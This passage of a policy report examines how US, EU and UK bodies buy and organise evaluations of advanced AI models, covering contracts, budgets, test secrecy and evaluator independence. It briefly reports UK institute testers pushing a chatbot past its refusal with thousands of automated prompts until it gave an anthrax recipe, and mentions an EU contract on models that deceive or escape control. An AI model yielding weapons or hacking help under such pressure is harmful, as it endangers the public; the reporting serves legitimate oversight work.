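GSA conceded much of this. Under the final clause, sellers need only make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that a model is accurate and objective and that it expresses uncertainty. The clause exempts fully open models from the rules on foreign control. Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI" language and said the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was (Will 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

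Part of the problem remains because sellers must still provide, on request, testing methods tied to principles that the clause no longer lists. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but said that "ideological content" could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said the final version was a significant improvement, though an administration with a political agenda could still interpret it broadly.

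McSherry's point matters to anyone building a tool. An evaluator can test whether a model gives the right date for an election, because people can agree on the answer. To test for "unsolicited ideological content", the evaluator must first decide which statements are ideological. The paying customer will have views about that, so a tool built to suit one administration may be worthless to the next.

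### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 a different part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, launched a public testing service called the AI Technology Evaluation. NIST intends to act as a neutral host between people who have data and people who have models (NIST, 2026).

Suppose a genetics laboratory has thousands of unpublished images and wants to know which model analyzes them best. It gives NIST the images and defines the task. Interested developers submit their models, and NIST runs them on its own system so that no developer sees the images. NIST then publishes each model's score and its uncertainty on a leaderboard. The results show the laboratory which model suits its work and give developers a comparison they can trust.

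The service began with three image tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks, depending on its capacity and how many people take part, and to handle sensitive but unclassified government data.

The design deals well with leaked questions and with sellers who choose a lenient tester. Its weakness is that participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor score can stay away. An agency cannot tell whether such a company's model is bad or the company was too busy to take part.

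A private evaluator could supply a dataset to NIST, but NIST gives data providers measurements of leading models and does not pay them. The service would be more useful to the industry if agencies paid firms to write good tasks and NIST ran them. The firms would earn money from their expertise, and neither they nor the developers would control the scores.

### Classified tests and withheld documents

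The public can see less of the government's work on hacking. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified assessments of AI models' cyber capabilities, and some people have proposed using outside assessors for these. The administration also has a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. In August 2026, White House officials said the government would review only closed models for security risks, not those that anyone can download, though this might change.

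Keeping such results secret is reasonable, since a report on how a model breaks into computers could help an attacker. But the government has also been reluctant to explain the framework itself. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued federal agencies over the lack of information, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The two sides reached an agreement in September. The White House's cyber office later declined to release key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

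This secrecy also makes it hard for new firms to enter the market, because a firm that does not know what the government tests for, or how, cannot build a better test to sell. The work is likely to go to companies that already have security clearances and government contacts. The PREFORMA archives, by contrast, published a list of what each tool had to do, and anyone could make an offer.

### White House control and the missing reports

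Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to a report ABC News carried on November 8, 2026. The centre had no permanent leader. Its director had lost the job within days of being hired in April, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in. The report also said that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun asking in August why the centre's reports on the safety of certain AI systems had suddenly stopped.

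Critics feared that officials might alter or withhold findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about CAISSI. It said in a statement that President Trump had formally established a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his science advisers to write a report on risks, and would ensure continued American leadership.

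The centre still publishes advice on method and has continued to report on at least one foreign model, so the claim that publication has stopped needs qualifying. On November 24 it issued draft guidance, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and invited comments until February 22. NIST's website also lists an item on GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-August, and 2026 evaluations of two earlier Chinese models. If the centre continues to publish nothing about American models, federal agencies will lack public results for the products they are most likely to buy.

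Nobody has produced evidence that officials changed a result. But the White House could influence what the public learns without changing any results, by keeping an awkward report private.

### Firms with a political customer

Every government agency answers to elected politicians, so an evaluator that works for one must accept that the agency's priorities will change. Since early 2025, NIST's AI center has dropped "safety" from its name, adopted the president's term for AI and had several leaders. NIST can extend its agreements with the five chemistry and biology firms until August 2030, but it decides year by year, and even an extended agreement doesn't guarantee any orders.

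A government contract also does less to help a young firm win other customers if the centre keeps the results private, because the firm cannot show them to a bank or a foreign government. Scale's agreement paid nothing, but Scale could publish DualChem and gained publicity from it.

The firm may also adjust its work to suit the customer without being told to. An evaluator that needs next year's order will hesitate to recommend a test likely to embarrass an American company the White House favours, and may readily propose a test for ideological content. The agency's managers would struggle to notice, because they would see only the tests the firm proposed.

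NIST could reduce some of this risk by guaranteeing a minimum order in the contract. The contract could also let the evaluator publish its methods and overall scores after a fixed delay, unless an official gives a written security reason to withhold them. A second customer helps more, because it lets the firm survive a refusal. SecureBio has one in Europe, and Scale has many, though several are companies whose models it tests.

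## The European AI Office's tender for model evaluations

In 2025 the European Commission's AI Office offered contracts worth up to 9.08 million euros to outside groups that would help it test the most capable AI models. The office enforces the EU's AI Act against the companies that make these models. American agencies have bought evaluations mainly to learn about AI systems or choose between them, but the AI Office can act on a bad result by telling a company to reduce a risk or restrict access to its model.

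### Why the AI Office needs its own tests

The AI Act has special rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable models have had to test them for "systemic risks", such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and take steps to reduce those risks. Because the developers do the testing or choose who does it, the Office needs some way to check their results.

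The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, ties the work to three articles of the law. Article 89 lets the Office monitor whether developers comply. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to comply, reduce a risk or restrict the model's availability. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since August 2, 2026 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026).

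Martino Lena argues that the Office is enforcing definitions it has little control over. Developers still largely decide what "safe" means and when they have tested enough. The Office would depend less on those decisions if it had its own tests and thresholds. Lena instead proposes a public taxonomy that would reveal developers' choices without dictating them. One advantage over private tests is that outsiders could argue about what the taxonomy revealed.

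The Office would have struggled to write all the tests with its own staff. Kai Zenner, a European Parliament adviser who helped draft the Act, said in 2025 that shortages of money and talent would be among the main obstacles to enforcing it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Zenner was speaking mostly about national governments, but the AI Office has to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

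### Six contracts

The Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for digital technology, pays for the tender. Bids were due on August 25, 2025 (Werner, 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The Office divided the work into six lots, and organisations could bid for each one separately.

FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. Its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), names two partners, the biosecurity group SecureBio and SaferAI, a French organisation that works on risk modelling. Nemesys Insights, Equistamp and GovAI, which studies AI governance, are subcontractors. The consultancy Capgemini (2026) leads the lot on cyberattacks with another consultancy, Wavestone, and LNE, France's national testing laboratory. Technopolis Group, a policy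 consultancy, leads the lot on sociotechnical risks, which include discrimination and threats to free speech. Its partners include the Dutch research organisation TNO and Algorithm Audit.

It is unclear who leads the other three lots. FAR.AI will also attack models to find their weaknesses as a subcontractor on the manipulation lot. The budgets below come from *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M* (SamuelK, 2025), a post by someone who helps organisations bid for EU contracts.

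| Lot | Advertised budget | Lead contractor |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI |
| Cyber offence | €2 million | Capgemini |
| Loss of control (models that deceive people or escape their control) | €1.8 million | Unclear |
| Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | Unclear |
| Sociotechnical risks | €1.2 million | Technopolis Group |
| Software for testing AI agents | €1.08 million | Unclear |

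The winners may have bid less than these amounts. FAR.AI's contract lasts three years, and Technopolis Group's runs from January 2026 to the end of 2028.

In a post, SamuelK complained that EU contracts for AI work usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork but not the subject. He advised organisations with fewer than 15 staff to find a partner and said that every bidder needed at least one significant earlier project. The results only partly support the complaint. Consultancies lead two of the three lots whose leader is known, but specialist non-profits won the CBRN lot, and both consultancies brought in partners with technical expertise. The partnerships also allowed small groups to take part, including SaferAI and Algorithm Audit, which might have found it hard to win a lot alone.

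### From a workshop to a test

The five risk lots follow much the same sequence. The contractor and the AI Office first hold workshops to produce a risk model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to a particular harm. They use it to write specific scenarios and set thresholds, the levels of ability that should concern the Office. The contractor then develops tests to show whether a model has reached a threshold.

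Suppose the cyber workshop considers a criminal gang that wants to shut down a hospital's computers but has little technical skill. The risk model would split the attack into steps, from finding a flaw in the hospital's software to spreading through its network. The experts might decide that such gangs can already manage the early steps but usually fail to spread through the network. They could then decide that a model crosses the threshold if it completes this last step in more than two of ten simulated hospitals without expert help. The contractor would build the simulated hospitals only after the experts had set this threshold.

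A contractor that works this way is less likely to produce a checklist tool than one given a finished list of things to test. But the limit of two in ten would be an informed guess, because no one has decades of data on attacks by AI-assisted gangs, and a developer whose model succeeded in three hospitals could reasonably ask why the limit was not four.

The contractors must also fit existing public tests into the same framework, and write a standard procedure and a report template for assessing risks. On request, they will carry out more complex evaluations, such as uplift studies. They will also brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents and safeguards. These briefings could help the Office correct its scenarios, which would otherwise go out of date within the three years.

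The Office therefore relies on one consortium for each subject to help define the danger, build the test for it and report new dangers. This saves time because the people who build a test understand the scenario behind it. It also gives the contractor considerable influence over which dangers the Office focuses on, and a briefing on a new danger may lead to a paid study of it. The Office has no second supplier working on the same risk, whereas it would in the early phases of a pre-commercial procurement. The Office's staff take part in the workshops, but this is a safeguard only if they know enough to disagree with the contractor.

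### Tools "private to the Commission"

The notice describes the new evaluation tools as "private to the Commission". Keeping a test out of training data matters more to a regulator than to most buyers, because a developer that could lose access to the European market has a strong reason to train its models to pass the test.

The notice doesn't settle who owns the tools. Under the Commission's usual terms for service contracts, which individual contracts can change, the EU owns whatever the contractor creates for it. The contractor keeps the rights to material it already had but gives the EU a free licence to use it. If the AI Office's contracts follow the usual terms, the suppliers will not be able to sell the new tests to anyone else, unlike suppliers in a pre-commercial procurement.

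A firm on those terms finishes the contract without a product and needs another contract to keep its staff employed. In effect, the AI Office has mostly bought a service, even though the results include tools.

SecureBio (2026) has a partial workaround for this problem. It will supply the Commission with tests it had already developed, including its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones only where the existing tests leave gaps. It can presumably keep offering the older tests to other customers while the new ones stay private. SecureBio will also give the questions to human experts so that the Office can compare a model's score with theirs, since a score of 60% means little on its own.

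The older tests are cheaper for the Commission but less secret. OpenAI and Anthropic have used SecureBio's virology questions on their own models. A developer that has seen its score on a test knows roughly what to expect when the regulator runs it. The Office would learn more from new tests but can afford few.

Even a new test may not stay secret for long. If the Office tests a closed model over the internet, its questions pass through the developer's computers, where staff could read them unless the developer has promised that they won't. Open-weight models avoid this problem because anyone can download them, so the Office can run them on its own machines.

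Keeping the questions secret could also cause trouble if the Office tries to act on a result. A developer that faces a fine will want to check the questions for errors. That would be reasonable, since OpenAI found faults in most of the SWE-bench Verified problems it audited. If the Office shows the developer the questions, it will need new ones for the next model, but if it refuses, a court may give the result little weight. The Office could reduce the problem by having a second group of experts check the questions beforehand and by showing the developer a sample it does not plan to reuse.

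### The same specialists in several countries

Several of the winners also work for other governments. SecureBio calls the European work its second major government contract, after the American one for chemical and biological tests. In October 2025 the British government awarded SaferAI a £63,542.92 contract to review how the UK's AI Security Institute assesses risks, according to DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *Justification* (2025), the official award notice. The government held no competition for the contract, citing "absence of competition for technical reasons".

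A second government customer makes these groups less dependent on the first, and the AI Office benefits from the experience its suppliers gained elsewhere.

Governments that hire the same people are likely to make the same mistakes. If SecureBio's specialists overlook a way of misusing a model, the American and European tests may both miss it, and officials could take their agreement as confirmation. The overlap also makes it harder to keep the tools private. SecureBio can keep the Commission's questions off its other customers' computers, but its staff will remember which kinds of question worked and use that knowledge in their next test.

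Supplier lock-in could occur even if the Commission owns every test question. The Office could legally give the tests to another group when the contracts end, but few groups have both virologists and experience in testing AI models. The British notice suggests how few there can be. If the Office wanted a second opinion on the CBRN work, most of the qualified people might already have worked on it.

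### Ties to developers and to the rules

The AI Office chooses and pays the evaluators, so developers have no direct leverage over them. This is a clear improvement on developers hiring their own testers, but the evaluators still have indirect ties to developers. Capgemini earns its money by helping other companies adopt technology, and it has partnerships with AI developers, including Mistral, a French company that the AI Act also covers. A harsh report on a partner's model could cost Capgemini more than the EU contract is worth. SecureBio has less at stake commercially, but it benefits when developers use its tests and give it access to new models. These ties do not show that either evaluator would bias its results.

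Some of the winners also helped prepare the rules they will now help enforce. Technopolis Group supported the AI Office in preparing the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was one of the thirteen appointed experts who led the drafting. People who know the reasons for a rule can write a better test for it, but they may also be slow to notice that the rule is weak. The Office would benefit from asking someone else to look for weaknesses in the rules.

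The developers also influenced the code. The Future of Life Institute summarises an investigation in which two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused the companies of using privileged access to weaken it. Nearly half of the organisations invited to special workshops for model providers were American companies, which is unsurprising because most of the leading models are American. The more serious complaint was that the 350 organisations representing civil society, academics and European businesses learned little about what companies said there. The Commission maintains that everyone had an equal chance to take part. If the complaint is right, an honest contractor could build an accurate test of a standard that the developers had already weakened. The Office could use the risk-modelling workshops to set thresholds that do not come from the code, though a company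 might challenge them for that reason.

The Commission's usual contract terms require a contractor to prevent conflicts of interest and to report any that arise. The Act is stricter about outside experts the Commission appoints to evaluate a model on its behalf under Article 92, requiring them to be independent of AI developers. It is unclear whether this requirement covers a contractor that only writes the test and leaves the Office to run it. A cautious Office would hold test writers to the same standard, because bias in the test does as much damage as bias in the person running it.

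In late 2026, the Office was still working out what independence should mean in practice. It had already held a workshop on this and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. On November 27 it announced another workshop, for January 2027, on "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside a developer for an extended period with access similar to an employee's. The European Commission's *Call for participants* asks what such evaluators should be free to publish, when a developer may delay or redact a finding, and whether evaluators should rotate or wait before changing jobs. These questions apply almost equally to the contractors the Office has already hired.

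In its announcement, the Office recommends a GovAI paper as background reading. GovAI is therefore advising the Office, if only through its publications, on the rules for a market it also supplies. This is a mild form of the influence that can lead to vendor capture, but the Office was open about this, cited other groups as well, and invited anyone with relevant experience to send a proposal.

### About three million euros a year

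The tender's 9.08 million euros comes to about 3 million a year for all six lots over three years. The American testing centre at NIST receives $10 million a year, and its British counterpart receives about eight times as much. The comparison is a little unfair, because those centres have other duties and the AI Office pays its own staff from a separate budget. Even so, the whole tender would pay for only about 25 specialists over the three years, at 120,000 euros each per year, with nothing left for computing.

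The CBRN lot is worth at most 600,000 euros a year, and six organisations share it. An equal split would give each of them 100,000 a year, less than the cost of one specialist. Building the hypothetical AI test described earlier and keeping it current for three years would cost 3 million euros, while the lot's budget for that period is 1.8 million. The contractors also have to run workshops, brief the Office and carry out studies on request. They can do all this within the budget only by building cheaper tests or reusing existing ones, as SecureBio plans to do.

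The contract will not matter much to Capgemini either, though for the opposite reason. The company had revenue of 22.5 billion euros in 2025, so even the full 2 million euros, received in one year, would be less than 0.01% of that. A large consultancy can absorb the cost of a slow public tender, but it has little reason to build a business around such a small customer.

Woollacott (2026), in *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, reports that the programme could lead to compulsory technical audits before developers release highly capable models in the EU. Such a rule would bring evaluators far more money than these contracts, just as the 2002 purchasing policy did for the security laboratories. But developers would then probably choose and pay the auditors, and the main advantage of the present arrangement would be lost unless the EU found another way to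 assign them.

### The work by late 2026

None of the known winners appears to have announced a finished test by early December 2026. Since the tools are private, the Office may have some that outsiders don't know about. But the timetable was tight. Technopolis Group first met with the Office in January 2026, seven months before the Commission's enforcement powers began, and Capgemini didn't announce its selection until November 5, three months after they began.

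The delay was awkward because Europe needed tests for hacking more urgently than for any other risk. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, gained access in September to Mythos 5, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Evaluators can't use a test environment such as a simulated hospital without access to the model. Unlike ENISA, the Commission can now demand access under the Act, but a developer that disputes the demand could still delay the Office by several months, and tests stay useful only for a short time.

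Two other EU bodies, ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre, confirmed in October that they were already testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. Public bodies can therefore do part of this work without the tender's contractors, at least for models they can download.

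In July 2026 the European Commission announced a separate call to establish a larger EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to start work in 2027 and to support the AI Office. The Commission wants to develop "homegrown expertise". The present contractors could bid for the new work or supply tests to whoever wins it, but the Commission might also need them less. Technopolis Group's contract lasts until the end of 2028, but a small evaluator deciding whether to hire another virologist would need to know what the Commission plans to buy after that.

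## The United Kingdom: an in-house institute and a policy to grow assurance firms

Britain hired its own AI testers, whereas the European AI Office pays outside groups to write its tests. Since November 2023, Britain's AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, has tested advanced AI models for the government and written free software for running such tests. Under a separate policy, the government also wants to build up private firms that check AI systems for paying clients. The two policies could conflict, because a firm may struggle to sell what the government gives away or to hire people the government already employs. They could also help each other if the free software lowers firms' costs and former government testers go to work for them.

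### Testers on the public payroll

The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute had roughly 100 staff and £360 million in government backing. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million in October for testing, research and technical standards.

The newspaper's reporter watched four of the institute's experts ask a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it produced a recipe. The same team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT in about six hours. The institute tells the company what it has found, and the company tries to fix the weakness. By spring 2026 the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers, according to the annual report of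 DSIT, the science and technology department that ran the institute.

Developers neither choose nor pay these testers, which makes the institute more independent than most private evaluators. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, also sold a stake in Anthropic after joining. But the institute has no regulatory power and needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models. Developers do not tell it how they train their leading models, and it keeps much of its own research private.

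As part of the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic will give up to £200 million in AI model credits to a new government biosecurity laboratory. The laboratory is separate from the institute, and the credits cost the companies less than their face value, but a gift this large gives the government one more reason to avoid a quarrel with companies whose models it tests.

### Inspect

The institute's free testing software is called Inspect. A test in Inspect has three parts: a dataset of questions or tasks, a "solver" that controls how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the results.

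Suppose a city council wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about housing benefit. The dataset might hold 300 questions from residents, each with a correct answer. The solver would put each question to the chatbot, perhaps along with the council's own rules, and the scorer would compare the reply with the correct answer. Inspect would run the test and record each exchange. The council could then run the same test on a rival supplier's model.

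Inspect is open source, so firms can use it commercially without asking permission. It protects the council against supplier lock-in, much as the PREFORMA file checkers protect archives, but only if the council owns its test questions.

The software does much less to help the council decide what to ask, so evaluation firms can still charge for knowing that. Someone has to notice, for example, that a wrong refusal harms a claimant more than a vague answer does, and then write questions that reveal wrong refusals.

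### What the institute buys outside

The institute bought a review of its risk-assessment methods from SaferAI for £63,542.92. The award notice from DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial records only one tender, although it lists offers ranging from the contract price to £64,000. The higher figure may have been the department's own estimate. Technical quality and price were both award criteria, but with a single bidder neither can have mattered much.

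Reviews like this are good practice for a testing body, because the institute's mistakes could mislead the whole government. However, the department responsible for the institute chose and paid the reviewer, so the reviewer was not fully independent. That price would pay for perhaps half a year of one well-paid specialist's work.

The AI Security Institute gives out far more money as grants, which total more than £15 million. That is about 4% of its £360 million backing, although the two figures may cover different periods. DSIT (2025) described one scheme, the Challenge Fund, as open to researchers and non-profit organisations worldwide, with priority for work that would not happen otherwise. That priority is sensible, and it addresses a problem US officials faced when they had to pick small-business projects with good commercial prospects. But grants to non-profits and foreign researchers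 are an indirect way to build a British industry, and commercial evaluation firms apparently could not apply.

### The 524 firms

The government's main evidence for a private industry is DSIT's market study, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (November 2024). It estimated that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, employed 12,572 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is the value of what they produced minus the cost of the goods and services they bought in. The department said the UK market was larger, relative to the size of the economy, than those of the United States, Germany or France.

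The total depends heavily on what counts as assurance. DSIT defines it as the tools and techniques used to measure, evaluate and communicate whether an AI system is trustworthy. That covers technical tests of a model, but also training courses, advice on strategy and help with setting up internal procedures. The firms themselves vary just as much:

| Type of firm | Number | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
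| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance companies | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

These categories do not show how many firms test AI systems independently. Without the developers and in-house adopters, the count falls to 266, or 51%, and some of those firms sell only advice or training. DSIT cites research by British regulators that found smaller providers tend to offer "hands-off governance audits", which examine how a company manages its AI. So the share that sells independent technical testing is probably well below half. Even those firms usually work for the company whose system they test, so few would be chosen and paid by someone else.

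The 84 specialised companies come closest to being an evaluation industry. Most are small, and together they produced £360 million of the total, or about £4.3 million each on average. A government study in 2023 had found only 17 such companies. DSIT treats this fivefold rise as growth, and some of it surely is, but the two counts come from separate studies, and the later search may have been more thorough. The department's later roadmap makes the count less clear by citing both 524 firms and "an estimated 161 UK-based assurance firms".

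Forecasts for the AI assurance market have risen faster than the market could have grown. The 2024 study projected that it would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if recent growth continued, or about 18% a year. Ten months later the department was using a forecast of £18.8 billion, which assumes that barriers to AI adoption disappear and requires growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. At that size, AI assurance would be nearly five times as large as Britain's mature cybersecurity assurance industry, which the 2024 study values at nearly £4 billion.

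Nearly all of the 1,347 business leaders surveyed for the study knew about risk assessments (98%) and performance testing (94%), but only 35% knew about red-teaming, the kind of attack the institute's experts made on the chatbot. Most customers bought assurance to protect their reputations. Firms that want to sell demanding tests of dangerous capabilities will have to find buyers among people who mostly have not heard of such tests.

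### Certifying people instead of firms

Customers who want an evaluation cannot easily tell a good firm from a bad one. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three remedies. An official body could certify individual professionals, as in law or medicine, or particular processes, such as a firm's method for auditing bias. Or the national accreditation service, UKAS, could accredit whole firms.

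The department chose to start with people rather than processes or firms. It rejected process certification for now because experts do not yet agree on the best methods, and certificates might give the impression that they do. A firm with a certified method would also hesitate to improve it. As a warning, the roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, a security certification scheme that American agencies came to rely on. Approval took six months to a year on average, and many companies stayed away because of the cost. Accreditation was difficult because firms offer such varied services that few common standards exist to judge them by.

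This was a reasonable choice for a young industry, and it partly avoids the danger of settling on a checklist too early. A skilled auditor can adapt when a new model fails in a new way, without waiting for someone to revise a certified process. Research conducted with the Alan Turing Institute for the roadmap also found that auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance.

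Professional certification does little to change who pays for the audit, though. A certified auditor still works for a firm that wants the client back next year. The American security laboratories were accredited, and critics still accused vendors of shopping among them. A professional body can help if it supports auditors who refuse to soften findings and revokes the certificates of those who agree to. No such body exists yet for AI assurance, and the code of ethics now in preparation is voluntary.

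Accreditation has continued separately. In January 2026, UKAS gave the standards company BSI an accreditation that BMTA, a measurement and testing association, called the world's first for certifying AI. The roadmap describes a UKAS pilot for certificates of AI management systems. These certificates concern how an organisation runs its AI work, and a company with excellent procedures can still have a model that gives bad answers.

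### The £11 million fund

In the roadmap, the government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to test highly capable AI. It reasoned that private investors have weak incentives to pay for such research and that outside firms rarely see how developers build their models. The first round of applications was to open in spring 2026.

An earlier, small grant programme, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, paid just over £500,000 to four teams working on bias in healthcare, recruitment, finance and higher education. It ended in March 2025, and anyone can now use the results. Each team got about £125,000, roughly a tenth of the 1.5 million euros assumed earlier for building an AI test.

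The largest known award connected with the new fund went to an established public-interest laboratory, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), which is Britain's national measurement institute. In January 2026 the department signed a contract with NPL to run a Centre for AI Measurement. DSIT's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026), the contract notice, gives the price as £10.5 million before tax, over four years from April 2026. The department awarded the contract without competition, citing "technical reasons", the same justification the government had used for the much smaller SaferAI contract.

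It is unclear how much this leaves for evaluation firms. NPL calls the centre a "cornerstone" of the innovation fund, and ITPro's *What the UK's new Centre for AI Measurement means for the future* reports that it is part of the £11 million. If the whole contract comes out of the fund, only about £500,000 remains, roughly what the Fairness Innovation Challenge cost. The notice does not give the source of the money. The fund was several months late by September but still had money. That month, *One year on* (2026), the programme for a conference held by the technology trade association techUK, asked what the fund should prioritise "as it opens for applications".

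NPL may still be a good investment. Evaluation firms need agreed ways to measure error and uncertainty, but no single firm has much reason to pay for developing them. Makers of PDF software had a similar need for shared test files. The centre is also supposed to help start-ups develop and validate their tools. But the contract's published targets include three research outputs a year and a total of three joint projects or industry events, which NPL could meet without helping any firm sell a tool. The number of tools that gained paying customers would be a better measure.

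### Slow work on the new profession

The group responsible for the new profession started work in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026) lists the group's three first-year tasks: the code of ethics, a list of the skills assurers need, and a map of the information they require from clients. In September all three were still in progress. A certification scheme will come later, probably starting with auditors.

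The group's membership carries some risk of vendor capture. BCS, the professional institute for IT, chairs it and already has a certification business that could benefit from the result. techUK leads its industry advisory group, which represents companies that build, buy and deploy AI. Those companies will help decide how much information an evaluator may reasonably ask them for. They should be included because they know which requests are impractical, but someone with no commercial stake should make the final decision.

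Politics has also slowed the work. In July 2026 the new Burnham government decided to disband DSIT and move its work to a larger business department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, told the chamber that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, which he called "an eternity in AI", Computer Weekly reports. The institute has since received its extra £120 million, eleven times the whole innovation fund, which suggests that the reorganisation threatens the private-industry policy more than the institute.

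### Customers, costs and staff

Whether the institute takes business from private evaluators depends on what they sell. It competes most directly with firms that developers hire to attack their advanced models, because a developer that has just received the institute's list of weaknesses has less reason to pay someone else to look for the same ones. But the loss to these firms is uncertain, because some of this work would never have gone to a private firm. For example, when Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 over fears about hacking, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and its links to the intelligence services probably helped.

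Most assurance firms serve customers that the institute does not. The specialised companies sell mainly to financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals, and a bank that wants to know whether its lending system treats applicants fairly cannot send it to the institute. In the roadmap, DSIT limits the institute's role to security risks from advanced AI. The count of specialised companies also rose while the government was setting up the institute. This is weak evidence because the count is in doubt, but it makes a severe loss of business unlikely.

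Some harms fall outside the institute's main work, which covers hacking, chemical and biological weapons and the manipulation of people. In a parliamentary exchange in May 2026 reproduced by Westminster Brief, the MP Anneliese Dodds said the institute's testing had not prevented xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images, and asked whether voluntary testing was still enough. A private evaluator could test for this kind of failure, but only if xAI wanted the test or the law required it.

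Inspect is free software, so it helps firms that write or interpret tests, which are the firms governments most need. Suppose it saves a firm 300,000 euros of the 1.5 million needed to build the hypothetical test. At 100,000 euros per customer, the firm then needs twelve private customers to break even instead of fifteen. Its rivals save the same amount, so some of the gain will reach buyers as lower prices. Inspect harms companies whose main product is software for running tests, since they have to offer something it lacks. DSIT's annual report calls Inspect "an international reference point", which suggests wide use but does not show how much money it has saved.

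The competition for staff may be the more serious problem. The institute pays up to £145,000 a year outside its senior leadership. Value added across the 524 assurance firms is about £80,000 per employee, which has to cover both wages and profit, so the average firm could not match the institute's top salary, although specialist companies may earn more per head. Small firms told the government they struggled to attract and keep people with the right skills. DSIT blames this mostly on a lack of training and qualifications. With about 100 staff, the institute is too small to have caused a shortage across an industry of 12,500, but it can employ a large share of the few people who know how to test the most advanced models.

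Those people may not stay. Many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty", which suggests a temporary posting. They could take their publicly funded training to evaluation firms, or back to the developers whose work evaluators are supposed to check. Government experience can lead to an evaluation firm. David Sully spent more than a decade in government defence and security work before co-founding Advai, a British company that attacks and tests AI systems. But he did so in 2020, three years before the institute existed, so Advai is not an example of a firm that grew out of the institute.

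### Government departments as customers

Private evaluators would gain more from steady customers than from any of these indirect effects, and the government could be one. But it has mostly asked its departments to manage the risks of buying AI themselves. *Guidelines for AI procurement* (2020), published by the UK government, lists ten main considerations, which include assessing a system's likely impact, avoiding supplier lock-in and continuing to test after purchase, but not hiring an independent evaluator. A department with its own specialists can follow this advice reasonably well, but one without them will probably rely on the seller.

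In 2024 DSIT planned to go further by building AI Management Essentials, a free questionnaire that suppliers would use to assess their own management of AI, into government purchasing. This could raise standards among small companies that have never thought about the subject, and give buyers something to compare. But Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, told The New York Times that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework", and a questionnaire that suppliers fill in themselves creates no work for outside testers.

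techUK reports that procurement teams increasingly treat AI governance as a contractual requirement, and that investors and insurers are asking for evidence of assurance. Its members include firms that sell assurance, so it has reason to be optimistic, and a requirement for good governance does not always mean an outside test.

The UK government has been more willing to pay for building tools. Its *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* lists AI assurance among the areas it will support, and can cover equipment, development and the first use of a new asset. It will not pay ordinary running costs after that, so a firm would still need customers to pay for updates to a test.

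## Proposals for a neutral body that assigns and pays evaluators

Purchasing rules can bring evaluators work without making them independent. Vendors shopped among the security laboratories, and Microsoft hired both assessors that examined GCC High. The leading AI companies are about to hire auditors in much the same way. On September 29, 2026, executives from six of them signed an accord with President Trump that calls for an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check each company's safety controls (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have since agreed to hire an auditor by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promise is voluntary and sets no date for the auditors to finish.

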